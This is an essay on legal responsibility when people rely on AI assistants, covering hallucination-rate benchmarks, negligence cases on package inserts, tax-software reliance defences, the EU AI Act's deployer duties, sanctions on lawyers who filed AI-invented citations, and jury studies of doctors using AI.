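People who want a single figure for an assistant's reliability often use its "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, publishes one from a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with both models at their highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 in November on a separate score for how many questions a model answers correctly.

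Neither hallucination rate is p. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 hard questions right, gives wrong answers to 20 and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. But someone who has just received an answer needs to know how many of the model's answers were wrong, which is 25% (20 of 80). Even 25% would overestimate p for everyday use, since the firm picks difficult questions and many wrong answers do no harm.

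A low rate can also mean that a model seldom answers. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in a September ranking by Artificial Analysis, but it is a tiny model and a poor choice as a source of knowledge.

How often a model guesses instead of declining to answer bears on whether a user had reason to check. A guess, unlike a refusal, gives her no signal to consult another source. If a vendor knows that its assistant guesses on more than half of the hard questions it can't answer, the vendor has a weak argument that she should have sensed the assistant's uncertainty.

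### What if errors become rare?

As models improve, harmful errors become rarer (p falls) and each check is worth less. At one harmful error in 10,000 answers, calling the pharmacist is worth $1.80, which is too little to justify spending ten minutes on it. A user who skipped the call would have behaved reasonably, even if her answer turned out to contain a harmful error.

The calculation is different for the vendor. Suppose its users ask ten million such questions a year. At the same error rate, they would suffer 1,000 harmful errors and lose $20 million. If they called a pharmacist about every question, they would spend $50 million worth of time to prevent $18 million of harm. But if the vendor could prevent the same harm by having the assistant consult a database of drug interactions, then under the formula it should do so at any cost below $18 million. So there is still a case for asking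 more of vendors, even as better models weaken the case for blaming users.

Assistants are not yet consistently reliable, even on easy questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score was 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time they are asked. A user can catch some of the occasional errors by asking again in a new conversation, which takes seconds, but this won't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

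Rare errors may also be harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Every reader began with the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the drop in accuracy. It also didn't test rare errors, since 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

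Complacency mainly weakens checks that depend on the user's own alertness. A pharmacist is as likely to catch an error on the user's thousandth question as on her first, but after 999 good answers the user may not think to call one. A court could reasonably count that experience in her favour if the earlier answers were about medicines, but she would have learned little about p for a drug interaction from answers about recipes and films.

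### When somebody else bears the loss

Under the formula, the caterer should clearly read the label on the jar. Suppose there is a 1% chance both that the assistant is wrong about nuts in the sauce and that a guest with an allergy eats it, and her injury would cost $500,000. If reading the label would catch the error nine times in ten, it reduces the expected cost of injury by $4,500 and takes a minute.

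Hand's formula is less satisfactory when it implies that the caterer need not check. Marta may decide that saving ten minutes is worth a small risk to her own health. If the caterer makes the same trade, her guest bears the risk while she saves the time. The formula gives a loss to the guest the same weight as a loss to the caterer, which is fairer than ignoring it, but it leaves out whether the guest agreed to the risk.

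Measuring the injury in money causes another problem. Compensation usually includes lost earnings, so a court that set L at the likely award would expect the caterer to be more careful with a surgeon than with the surgeon's cleaner, a result few people would defend. Some professions avoid such calculations by requiring their members to verify what they submit or sign.

When a check would take too much work, the caterer can instead tell her guests that she hasn't confirmed the ingredients. This takes almost no effort and lets the person with the allergy decide whether to eat the sauce.

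## Does following the instructions excuse a user who causes harm or breaks a rule?

Suppose the caterer had followed the vendor's guidance before she served the sauce. OpenAI's terms tell users to evaluate output for accuracy, so she read the answer twice and found nothing odd, but her guest still collapsed. She might expect credit for following the guidance if ignoring it would have counted against her. Judges have heard similar arguments from doctors, pharmacists and taxpayers, and have generally given less weight to following instructions than to departing from them.

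### When a doctor departs from the package insert

In June 1965 Helen Mulder went to Frank Mork, a general practitioner in Minnesota, with an ear infection. Penicillin didn't help, so he prescribed Chloromycetin, the antibiotic in the *Stevens* case. In the package insert, Parke, Davis told doctors to keep it for serious infections that safer drugs would not treat, and to run blood tests during treatment. Mork knew this, but he chose a different dose from the recommended one and did not take the white-cell counts that an expert witness considered proper practice. He and a colleague renewed the prescription several times. Mulder's bone marrow stopped making enough blood cells, and she died in January 1966.

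In *Mulder v. Parke Davis & Company* (1970), the Minnesota Supreme Court cleared the company because the doctor, Mork, already knew everything in its warning, but it ordered a new trial against him. The court held that departing from a manufacturer's recommendations is prima facie evidence of negligence, which can support a verdict against the doctor unless he answers it. A medical expert must first testify that the departure caused the injury. The doctor then has to give his reasons, and a jury usually decides whether they are good enough. The court reasoned that a manufacturer has a far better opportunity than an ordinary practitioner to know how its product should be used.

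The Minnesota Supreme Court soon narrowed its rule in *Lhotka v. Larson* (1976), where the majority held that a departure from instructions is prima facie evidence only if the instructions were "clear and explicit". Karen Lhotka's doctor had given her the sedative Seconal by mouth during a premature labour, and her daughter was born with severe brain damage. The manufacturer advised against injecting the drug when the fetus was immature, but gave no warning about taking it by mouth. Four judges dissented. One, Nicholas Chanak, pointed out that the drug was chemically the same either way, and would have let the jury decide whether the manufacturer's recommendations were clear enough to alert a careful doctor.

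The Utah Supreme Court rejected Minnesota's *Mulder* rule altogether in *Ramon by and Through Ramon v. Farr* (1989). Dr Boyd Farr had injected the anaesthetic Marcaine near a patient's cervix about an hour before she gave birth, a use that the manufacturer did not recommend "until further clinical experience is gained". The baby had seizures and was left with permanent disabilities, but a jury found for Farr. The court upheld the verdict, finding no evidence that injecting the mother could have hurt the child. It added that a jury may weigh a package insert alongside expert testimony, but that the insert does not set the standard of care by itself. Manufacturers use inserts to advertise the drug and satisfy the regulator as well as to inform doctors, and a regulator demands stricter proof than a doctor needs when treating one patient. Only a few other states had followed *Mulder*, and one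 of them, Illinois, appeared to have retreated from it.

The Utah court's objection applies with more force to AI vendors' guidance. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug's insert before the drug goes on sale. No regulator approves OpenAI's terms of use, and the company also uses them to limit its own liability. An instruction in such terms may be there to protect the vendor from lawsuits, and following it is not always what a careful user needs to do.

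### Following orders and following custom

A patient named Jensen sued Walgreens in Utah over the risks of taking two drugs together. Walgreens argued that only the doctor had a duty to warn, because its pharmacist had dispensed an approved drug exactly as prescribed. The trial judge disagreed, and Walgreens took the question to the Utah Supreme Court, which ruled in 2025. According to Casemine's *Patient-Specific Risks Fall Outside Utah’s Learned Intermediary Rule for Pharmacists*, following a doctor's prescription does not protect a pharmacist from claims about risks specific to the patient. The commentary cites a 2002 Illinois case in which a pharmacy filled a prescription that was unsafe for a customer it knew was allergic to aspirin.

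Filling a prescription correctly is normally good evidence that a pharmacist took care, but it is not enough when the pharmacist knows something the doctor overlooked. Likewise, if the wedding guest had mentioned her allergy when she accepted the invitation, the caterer could not excuse herself by showing that she had done everything the vendor asked.

People also defend themselves by showing that they followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand considered this defence in the Second Circuit's *The TJ Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. A radio forecast the evening before would have persuaded careful captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could point out that they were not yet standard in the trade.

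Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that it is never the final test, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". There was no settled custom in this case anyway, since some tugs had radios and others did not. The tugs' owner had to bear part of the loss.

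The caterer could offer evidence that other caterers ask assistants about ingredients and seldom read the label. A court should consider this evidence, since it shows what people in her position ordinarily do. But reading a label takes a minute, so a judge could still decide that the whole trade is careless.

### The TurboTax defence

Tax software is the closest consumer parallel to an AI assistant. People use it because they don't know the rules, but they are responsible to the government for what it produces. In the United States, a taxpayer who understates her tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater, faces a penalty of 20% of the resulting underpayment. She avoids the penalty if she had reasonable cause for the error and acted in good faith. The most important factor is usually how much effort she made to work out the right amount.

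Relying on an adviser can be reasonable cause. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court required a taxpayer to show three things:

1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify relying on them.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied on the adviser's judgment in good faith.

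Even a taxpayer who has paid for advice must review the return and catch any obvious errors, as Freeman Law's *IRS Tax Penalties and the Tax Professional Reliance Defense* points out.

Taxpayers who blame software for their tax errors usually lose. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects Geithner Defense* (2010) reprints part of a ruling against a Ms. Lam, who cited a Wikipedia article to show that Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, had also made tax mistakes using TurboTax. The court rejected misuse of the program as a defence, "even if unintentional or accidental", and repeated its standard remark that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it". It also rejected the software excuse in *Bulas* (2011) and *Langley* (2013).

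According to Marr's *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney, was the first taxpayer to win with this defence. His wife had received interest from her mother's estate, reported on a form the couple had never seen before, so he bought a more sophisticated version of his software to handle it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake that kept the interest off the return. He then reviewed the return and ran the program's checks, and neither revealed the problem. In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), the US Tax Court judge cancelled a penalty of $1,859. Marr calls the decision wrongful, and it has no force as precedent, but it fits the rule about effort well because Olsen recognised that the form was unfamiliar and took a precaution.

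A couple named Busch made a similar mistake and lost. They entered the $21,201.25 they had paid in mortgage interest, but the software ignored the decimal point and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125, as Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest* recounts. Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* attributes the result to their failure to review the return. The software contributed more to their error than to Olsen's, but anyone who looked at the return could see that the deduction was a hundred times too large, even without knowing about tax.

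A human preparer's oversight may not excuse the taxpayer either. In a 2011 case described by the Journal of Accountancy, the court upheld a penalty against the Woodsums, whose preparer had left an item off their return. It reasoned that they had not relied on bad advice, since nobody had advised them to omit the item. However, Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) reports that the Tax Court rejected the tax authority's "blanket assertion" that a software malfunction can never be reasonable cause. The taxpayer in that case still got no relief.

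### When the software gives the wrong advice

Most of these cases involve a wrong or missing figure. A user may instead give an AI assistant correct facts and get a false answer, which is closer to what Jiaxing Huang says happened to her.

Huang's parents, who lived abroad, gave her money in 2015 and 2016 to help her move to the United States and buy a house. TurboTax's guidance for gift recipients read, "no matter how much or how little, you don't report anything". That was wrong for large gifts from abroad, which recipients have to report on Form 3520 even if they owe no tax. Huang learned of the form in 2018 and filed it promptly. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) fined her about $91,000, later reduced to about $36,500. She paid and sued for a refund, arguing that relying on TurboTax was like relying on a competent professional.

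In *Huang v. United States of America* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California let that claim proceed. He cited *Olsen*, the obscurity of the rule and Huang's prompt correction. The government pointed to a 2018 case in which the same district had rejected reliance on TurboTax as an excuse, but that court had ruled after seeing the evidence, and Huang's case had only begun. The judge did not decide whether a program can count as a professional.

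A year later the IRS itself agreed that a similar claim should go forward in *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Jinming Zhang had received $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China. She filed her return with TurboTax but did not file Form 3520. The IRS fined her $71,777, the maximum of 25%, and later reduced the fine by a fifth. Her claim looks weaker than Huang's in one respect, because she had studied for a master's degree in accounting and worked as an auditor, and a taxpayer's education counts in judging whether reliance was reasonable.

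If Huang had asked an AI assistant instead, she would probably have had more trouble with the first part of the *Neonatology* test. TurboTax's maker sells it for preparing tax returns, while an assistant's vendor tells users not to treat its output as professional advice. The IRS could quote those terms against her even though it never agreed to them. She might do better on the other two parts, because a saved conversation would show which facts she gave and what the assistant answered.

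The government has also issued warnings. RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) quotes the IRS as telling taxpayers not to rely on AI for "complex tax questions" and to verify what it tells them. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps taxpayers in disputes with the IRS, warned in *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) that AI answers might not be accurate on complex questions. A taxpayer who ignores this advice will find it harder to prove that she took ordinary care. But she may not realise that her question is complex. Whether to report a gift from one's parents, for example, sounds simple to someone who doesn't know about Form 3520.

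People who rely on a government agency's advice can get more protection, depending on how the agency gives it. Tax Notes' *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (2025) describes a Californian agency's plan to have call-centre staff look up answers with generative AI. If the agency's written advice is wrong, taxpayers who relied on it are excused from the tax as well as the penalties and interest. The staff would give the AI-assisted answers only by phone, so a caller who followed a wrong one would not have this protection.

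Gray Reed notes that it is also unsettled whether a taxpayer can rely on an accountant who used AI. She should generally be able to, since she relies on the accountant's judgment and cannot supervise how the accountant reached it. Her case would be weaker if she knew that the accountant was forwarding a chatbot's answers without reading them.

A taxpayer in the United Kingdom also used AI to argue about reliance and filed a draft argument that cited three non-existent decisions, according to ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI*. In one of them, a tribunal had supposedly found that someone reasonably relied on an accountant and on official guidance.

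Tax law can be more forgiving than tort law. When the Tax Court excused Olsen from the penalty, he still had to pay the missing tax, so the government lost little. But if a court excused the caterer, her guest would have to find another way to pay for treatment.

### The European Union's rule for deployers

The European Union has made following the instructions a legal duty in its own right. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to take steps to ensure that they use the system according to its provider's instructions. They must also monitor how it works and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Lawmakers have postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment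 and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Following the instructions does not give a deployer immunity. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Its other legal duties still apply, so an employer that followed the manual perfectly could still lose a discrimination claim from an applicant whom the software had unfairly rejected.

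The AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems definite instructions to follow, because providers must describe the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. A person who asks an assistant about a sauce gets no such instructions, because that use is not on the Act's high-risk list. An employer who turns a general-purpose assistant into a recruitment tool may take on the provider's duties, including the duty to write the instructions.

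The European Commission wanted to go further in its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022. Under article 4(3), an injured person could have established fault by proving that the deployer had not used or monitored a high-risk system according to the instructions. If that fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and the output had led to the damage, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. The deployer could then have tried to rebut that presumption.

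Suppose the instructions required an employer to have a trained recruiter review every rejection, and the employer skipped the reviews. A rejected applicant would normally struggle to prove that a review would have changed the result. The presumption would have made the employer show that a review would not have changed it. The draft contained no matching presumption in favor of an employer who had carried out every review.

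The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by a deployer's carelessness therefore still depend mainly on each country's rules of fault and proof. The EU's new strict liability for defective products covers producers, so it does not fill this gap.

### Is the imbalance justified?

Breaking one necessary instruction can prove that a user was negligent, but following it proves only that the user took that precaution. This is partly because being careful usually takes several precautions. Running a red light is careless however well the person drives otherwise, but a driver who stops at the light may be texting a minute later.

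The people who get hurt also had no say in the instructions. If following the instructions excused the caterer, a vendor could lower the standard of care owed to her guests by writing easier ones. The vendor would have a commercial reason to do so, since users prefer a product that takes little effort to use.

But the reasoning in *Mulder* should sometimes help the person who complied. If departing from a manufacturer's advice is suspicious because the manufacturer knows its product best, then following its specific advice is good evidence of care. If Mork had given the recommended dose for a serious infection that safer drugs would not treat, and had ordered the blood tests, he would have had a strong defence even if Mulder had died. The Utah court's approach allows this more easily, because a jury that may count an insert against a doctor may also count it in his favour.

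### What if the instruction is only to "evaluate"?

The Minnesota court listed what a manufacturer must tell doctors before their departure from its instructions counts as prima facie evidence, and OpenAI's terms provide very little of that information.

| What the manufacturer must state | Parke, Davis, on Chloromycetin | OpenAI, on output |
|---|---|---|
| When to use the product | When less dangerous drugs will not work | No particular conditions |
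| What it is for | Serious infections that it can treat | No particular task |
| Precautions | Blood tests during treatment | Evaluate for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate" |
| Dangers | Serious and even fatal blood disorders | Output may be inaccurate |

Under *Lhotka*, an instruction this vague would not support the rule, and using it that way would also be unfair. Mork could have proved that he complied by producing the blood test results. The caterer can prove that she read the answer twice, but anyone who wants to blame her can reply that a proper evaluation would have found the error. Any wrong answer would then put her in breach, as with Anthropic's rule about confirming every output.

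Chanak's dissent suggests a more generous reading, in which a jury asks whether the wording would have alerted a careful person to what she needed to do. "Evaluate" might pass that test for the caterer, because someone told to evaluate an answer about nuts should think to check the label on the jar. But her carelessness would be her failure to read the label, and a court could blame her for that even if OpenAI had written nothing.

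The same word is much less helpful to someone in Huang's position. Suppose she had asked an assistant about her parents' gifts, been told she didn't need to report them, and then evaluated the answer by looking at TurboTax's website. She would have found the same mistake there. That was a sensible check for a layperson, and a court should give her credit for it even though it failed.

More specific guidance can fairly carry more weight. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations, including those about housing, before a user acts on them. A landlord who ranks rental applications with Claude and skips that review has not followed a clear instruction. If he wrongly turns down an applicant as a result, a court could reasonably expect him to explain why he skipped it.

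## Why do courts hold lawyers and other professionals to a stricter standard?

A lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case almost never has a good explanation, whereas the landlord who skips a review may. Lawyers have told judges that they didn't know AI makes things up, that their staff used it against the firm's rules, or that they took a client's word for the research. In the leading cases, such explanations sometimes reduced the penalty but never cleared the lawyer.

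### A duty that cannot be delegated

Lawyers often hand research to trainees, colleagues and software, but they remain responsible for what they file. Someone must sign every filing in American federal courts, and in the trial courts the signer certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law behind it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that this duty is personal. A lawyer cannot leave the checking to a trusted partner, because his signature certifies that he has applied his own judgment.

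Tort law similarly holds a hospital with a non-delegable duty to its patients liable for an outside contractor's careless treatment, even if it chose the contractor carefully. Iong (2026) reports in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* that some legal theorists would treat AI the same way, making hospitals liable for an AI system's mistakes no matter how independently it worked.

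A lawyer's duty doesn't extend to guaranteeing that everything in a brief is right. A lawyer who honestly misunderstands a difficult judgment has usually done what the rule requires, but only if they read it.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an airline asked a federal judge in New York to dismiss a passenger's injury claim. The passenger's lawyers had a limited research subscription, so one of them used ChatGPT to look for helpful cases. A colleague signed the resulting brief without reading the cases, at least six of which did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, as Damien Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of such rulings.

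The lawyer who did the research said it hadn't occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. Judge Kevin Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. Castel mainly faulted them for standing by the cases after others challenged them.

England's High Court considered two such cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). Frederick Ayinde's barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute and could not explain to the court's satisfaction where they came from. Hamad Al-Haroun had used AI tools to research his own claim against a bank, and his solicitor had put the results before the court without checking them. The judges were astonished that the solicitor had relied on the client for the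 law, rather than the other way round.

The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided against them, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about how others had supervised her. Her inexperience helped her avoid the most serious consequence, but it did not make the filing acceptable.

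In *Noland v. Land* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to draft his briefs in an employment case before the California Court of Appeal, and 21 of the 23 quotations in the first brief were false. He apologised and said he hadn't known that AI could fabricate legal authority. The judges believed him, but they pointed out that newspapers had covered the problem for years and that the State Bar of California had published guidance on it in November 2023. His ignorance was itself a failure to keep up with his profession's tools. The court fined him $10,000, an amount it called conservative because he was remorseful.

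The court was more lenient with his client, Sylvia Noland. It could have dismissed her appeal over the false quotations, but there was no sign she knew about them, so it considered her arguments and rejected them on their merits.

The fullest explanation of the rule so far is in *LNU v. Blanche*, a Ninth Circuit federal appeal ruling from June 2026. Mike Sethi and William Rounds ran asylum appeals at a California firm where unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments. The firm banned AI, and the lawyers admitted they did "not normally vet citations". Sethi signed a brief that relied on two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder".

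When Rounds noticed the problem, Sethi told the court that these were typing errors for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Those cases are real, but they have different reference numbers and don't support the points in the brief. At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that somebody might have.

The court held that whether anyone had used AI, or knew that it made mistakes, mattered only to the question of honesty. Lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not while researching. A case invented by a human is just as unacceptable as one invented by AI. The judges fined the two men $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months.

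That suspension is a poor guide to the penalty for one unchecked citation, because the judges attributed its severity to the repeated false statements and said that a prompt admission might have led to a lighter penalty. Chief Judge Elrod wrote much the same in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), where a lawyer paid $2,500 after filing 16 fabricated quotations and blaming them on "publicly available versions of the cases".

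Penalties elsewhere vary widely. A federal judge in Maine only required a lawyer to take a course on AI and set up checking procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). In Mississippi, a judge removed all four lawyers from a lawsuit in which both sides had cited invented cases, the law firm Steptoe reports. A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

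### Does it matter what the vendor said?

None of the three American appeal rulings depended on a vendor's warning. In *Noland*, the court based its view of what the lawyer should have known on the press and the State Bar. *Fletcher* came closest, because Elrod cited an OpenAI article on why language models hallucinate. She used it to show that the problem would persist, and did not suggest that the lawyer had ignored a notice. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a lawyer whose software carried no warning would be in the same position as one who had dismissed several.

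Buying a specialist product doesn't help much either. When researchers tested AI research tools from the two main legal publishers in 2024, the tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. The products may have improved since. But the legal data company Vaquill reports that in April 2026 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, said in the case of a lawyer who had used such a tool that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

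A firm's own rules can protect the firm. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee filed quotations that didn't exist. After learning of the problem, he deleted the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court didn't penalize the firm, but ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. That seems sensible, since the firm had done what an employer can do, and only the lawyer was in a position to read the cases.

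### People who represent themselves

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide on 10 October 2026, up by half since mid-May. Of these, 1,492 were American. Vaquill counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer and 885 that involved someone without a lawyer. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

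These figures count rulings in which a court addressed the problem, and some entries record only a warning. Nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI, so the rise could reflect wider use, more careless use, or more checking by judges and opponents. Many invented citations presumably escape notice. In *Noland*, even the opposing lawyers seem to have been unaware of the invented citations until the court raised the matter, which is partly why the judges refused to award those lawyers a share of the sanctions.

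People who represent themselves have no licence to lose and no training in legal research, but they sign their filings too. The Ninth Circuit expects whoever submits a document, lawyer or not, to have read the authorities it cites. Other courts have varied in how much they hold against a layperson:

- In Western Australia in 2023, a court dismissed Mr Nash's appeal, which cited fictitious cases, but imposed no penalty.
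- In Maine the same year, a court dismissed a self-represented claimant's case and made the claimant pay the other side's legal fees.
- In Mississippi in 2025, a federal judge made a man who was suing Amazon pay what the company had spent on responding to his fabricated citations.
- In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's costs. He said he had hired an online consultant who claimed to be a lawyer, and didn't know that the consultant would use AI.

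Kruse paid as much as Noland's lawyer did, although he had no professional training and, by his account, thought he was relying on someone who did. The amount seems easier to defend as compensation than as a fair measure of blame, because his opponent had to pay a lawyer to respond to law that did not exist. A court can make a litigant cover that cost without punishing him as a wrongdoer.

There is a good case for punishing litigants without lawyers leniently. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), is not surprised that people who cannot afford a lawyer turn to free or cheap AI tools, and she considers it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them. But the type of mistake matters. Anyone can check whether a case exists by searching a free database such as CourtListener, while judging whether a real case supports an argument takes skill that a layperson lacks.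 A court could reasonably expect everyone to do the first check, at least after one warning, and only lawyers to do the second.

Some courts now state the duty explicitly. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit had considered an AI rule covering both lawyers and self-represented litigants, but decided its existing rules were enough. A specific rule probably adds little for lawyers, who already have the duty, but it could help self-represented litigants who read the filing instructions and would not otherwise think to look up the cases.

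### How much review does a professional owe?

Outside the courtroom, lawyers have more room to rely on AI. The American Bar Association, the main national organisation of lawyers, gave its view in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory because each state makes its own rules. Under it, lawyers must understand reasonably well what their tools can and cannot do, though they need not become experts in AI. They must also protect clients' confidences, supervise the people who work for them, and charge honestly for work that AI has shortened. Managers must set clear policies on using AI.

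The Association says the right amount of review depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks for ideas before a meeting may need to check very little, because a bad idea does no harm if she discards it. If she wants summaries of a large set of contracts, she can test the tool by reading a sample of them herself. If the summaries are accurate, she may not need to read all the rest. Before she files anything in court, however, she has to review the analysis and the citations and correct any mistakes.

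This is one of the few pieces of professional guidance that describe how reliance on AI can become reasonable. It lets the lawyer choose the sample size, but a small sample can miss a substantial error rate. If she checks the summaries of 50 contracts against the originals and finds no errors, the tool could still be getting about 6% of summaries wrong, or 60 in a set of 1,000. That may be acceptable for deciding which contracts to read first, but not for promising a buyer that none of them contains a penalty clause.

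Newer guidance is firmer about court documents. In a December 2025 note to the Ninth Circuit's rules, an advisory committee explained that anyone who signs a filing attests to having reviewed it and takes responsibility for its accuracy, however it was prepared. California's State Bar says competence takes more than finding and removing false results. By that standard, a lawyer who confirms that every case exists but relies on the software's interpretation of them has not acted competently.

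### Doctors can be blamed either way

A doctor often can't check an AI system's advice the way a lawyer can look up a case. Suppose the system recommends a lower dose of a drug than doctors usually give. If the doctor follows the advice and the illness gets worse, the patient can complain that the doctor departed from normal practice. If the doctor gives the usual dose and the side effects cause lasting harm, the patient can complain that the doctor ignored a warning.

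According to Iong, most legal experts treat AI as a tool and hold the doctor responsible for the final decision, so she may be negligent if she carelessly follows bad advice. But if a tool becomes accurate enough to be part of ordinary care, she may also be negligent for ignoring it. Iong worries that doctors will then defer to the system against their own judgment, knowing that a court will later compare their decision with its output.

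Two experiments tested how ordinary people, who sit on American juries, might judge such cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

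When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Doctors were therefore safest giving standard care that the AI had recommended. Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability was unlikely to deter doctors from using AI and might encourage them, since following its advice did not bring the heavy blame that legal scholars had predicted.

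*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) examined how people judge radiologists who overrule AI software. More than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, about 50% sided with the patient. When the AI had spotted it and the radiologist had disagreed, about 73% did. For the cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Participants sided with the patient almost as often when the AI had made the same mistake as when the radiologist had used no AI.

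The radiologist had read the same scan in each version, so the participants were using the AI's finding as evidence of what a careful person would have seen. That is reasonable if the system rarely raises false alarms, because a radiologist then needs a good reason to overrule it. But if it flags many healthy scans, she has to overrule it regularly, and a jury will see only the occasion when she was wrong. Participants were generally more lenient when they were told how often the system made errors. A vendor that publishes false-alarm rates therefore gives doctors evidence they can use in their defence.

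Neither experiment reproduces a trial, because the participants read short stories, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. The comparisons between versions of a story are more informative than the percentages, which could be quite different in a real trial.

### Is the stricter standard fair?

The argument for a stricter standard is that clients pay professionals to check what clients cannot check themselves. A lawyer who bills for a brief without reading the cases it cites has charged for checking the client didn't get. Judges and opponents also depend on that checking. In *Noland*, the court spent what it called excessive time looking for authorities that did not exist and then researching the questions without the lawyer's help.

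This argument is very strong for invented cases. In the Hand formula's terms, the burden is a few minutes of checking, which catches nearly every fake, while the loss can include the client's whole case. A heavy workload is a weak excuse for skipping such a quick check, particularly for lawyers who choose how many clients to accept.

The argument for a stricter standard is weaker for errors that a competent person can miss, because paying someone to find mistakes gives her a reason to look for them but doesn't ensure that she can see them. The Ninth Circuit warned that a false description of a real case is harder to notice than a fake case, and that some such errors look just like poor legal reasoning. Doctors with training in AI still did worse when researchers planted errors in the AI's advice.

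Time also matters more in a hospital, where a radiologist may not control how many scans she reads in a shift. If her employer bought the software so that she could read twice as many, it is unfair to judge her as though she had unlimited time for each one. It would be better to place a non-delegable duty on the hospital, since it sets the pace and can afford insurance. The radiologist would still be responsible for ignoring something obvious.

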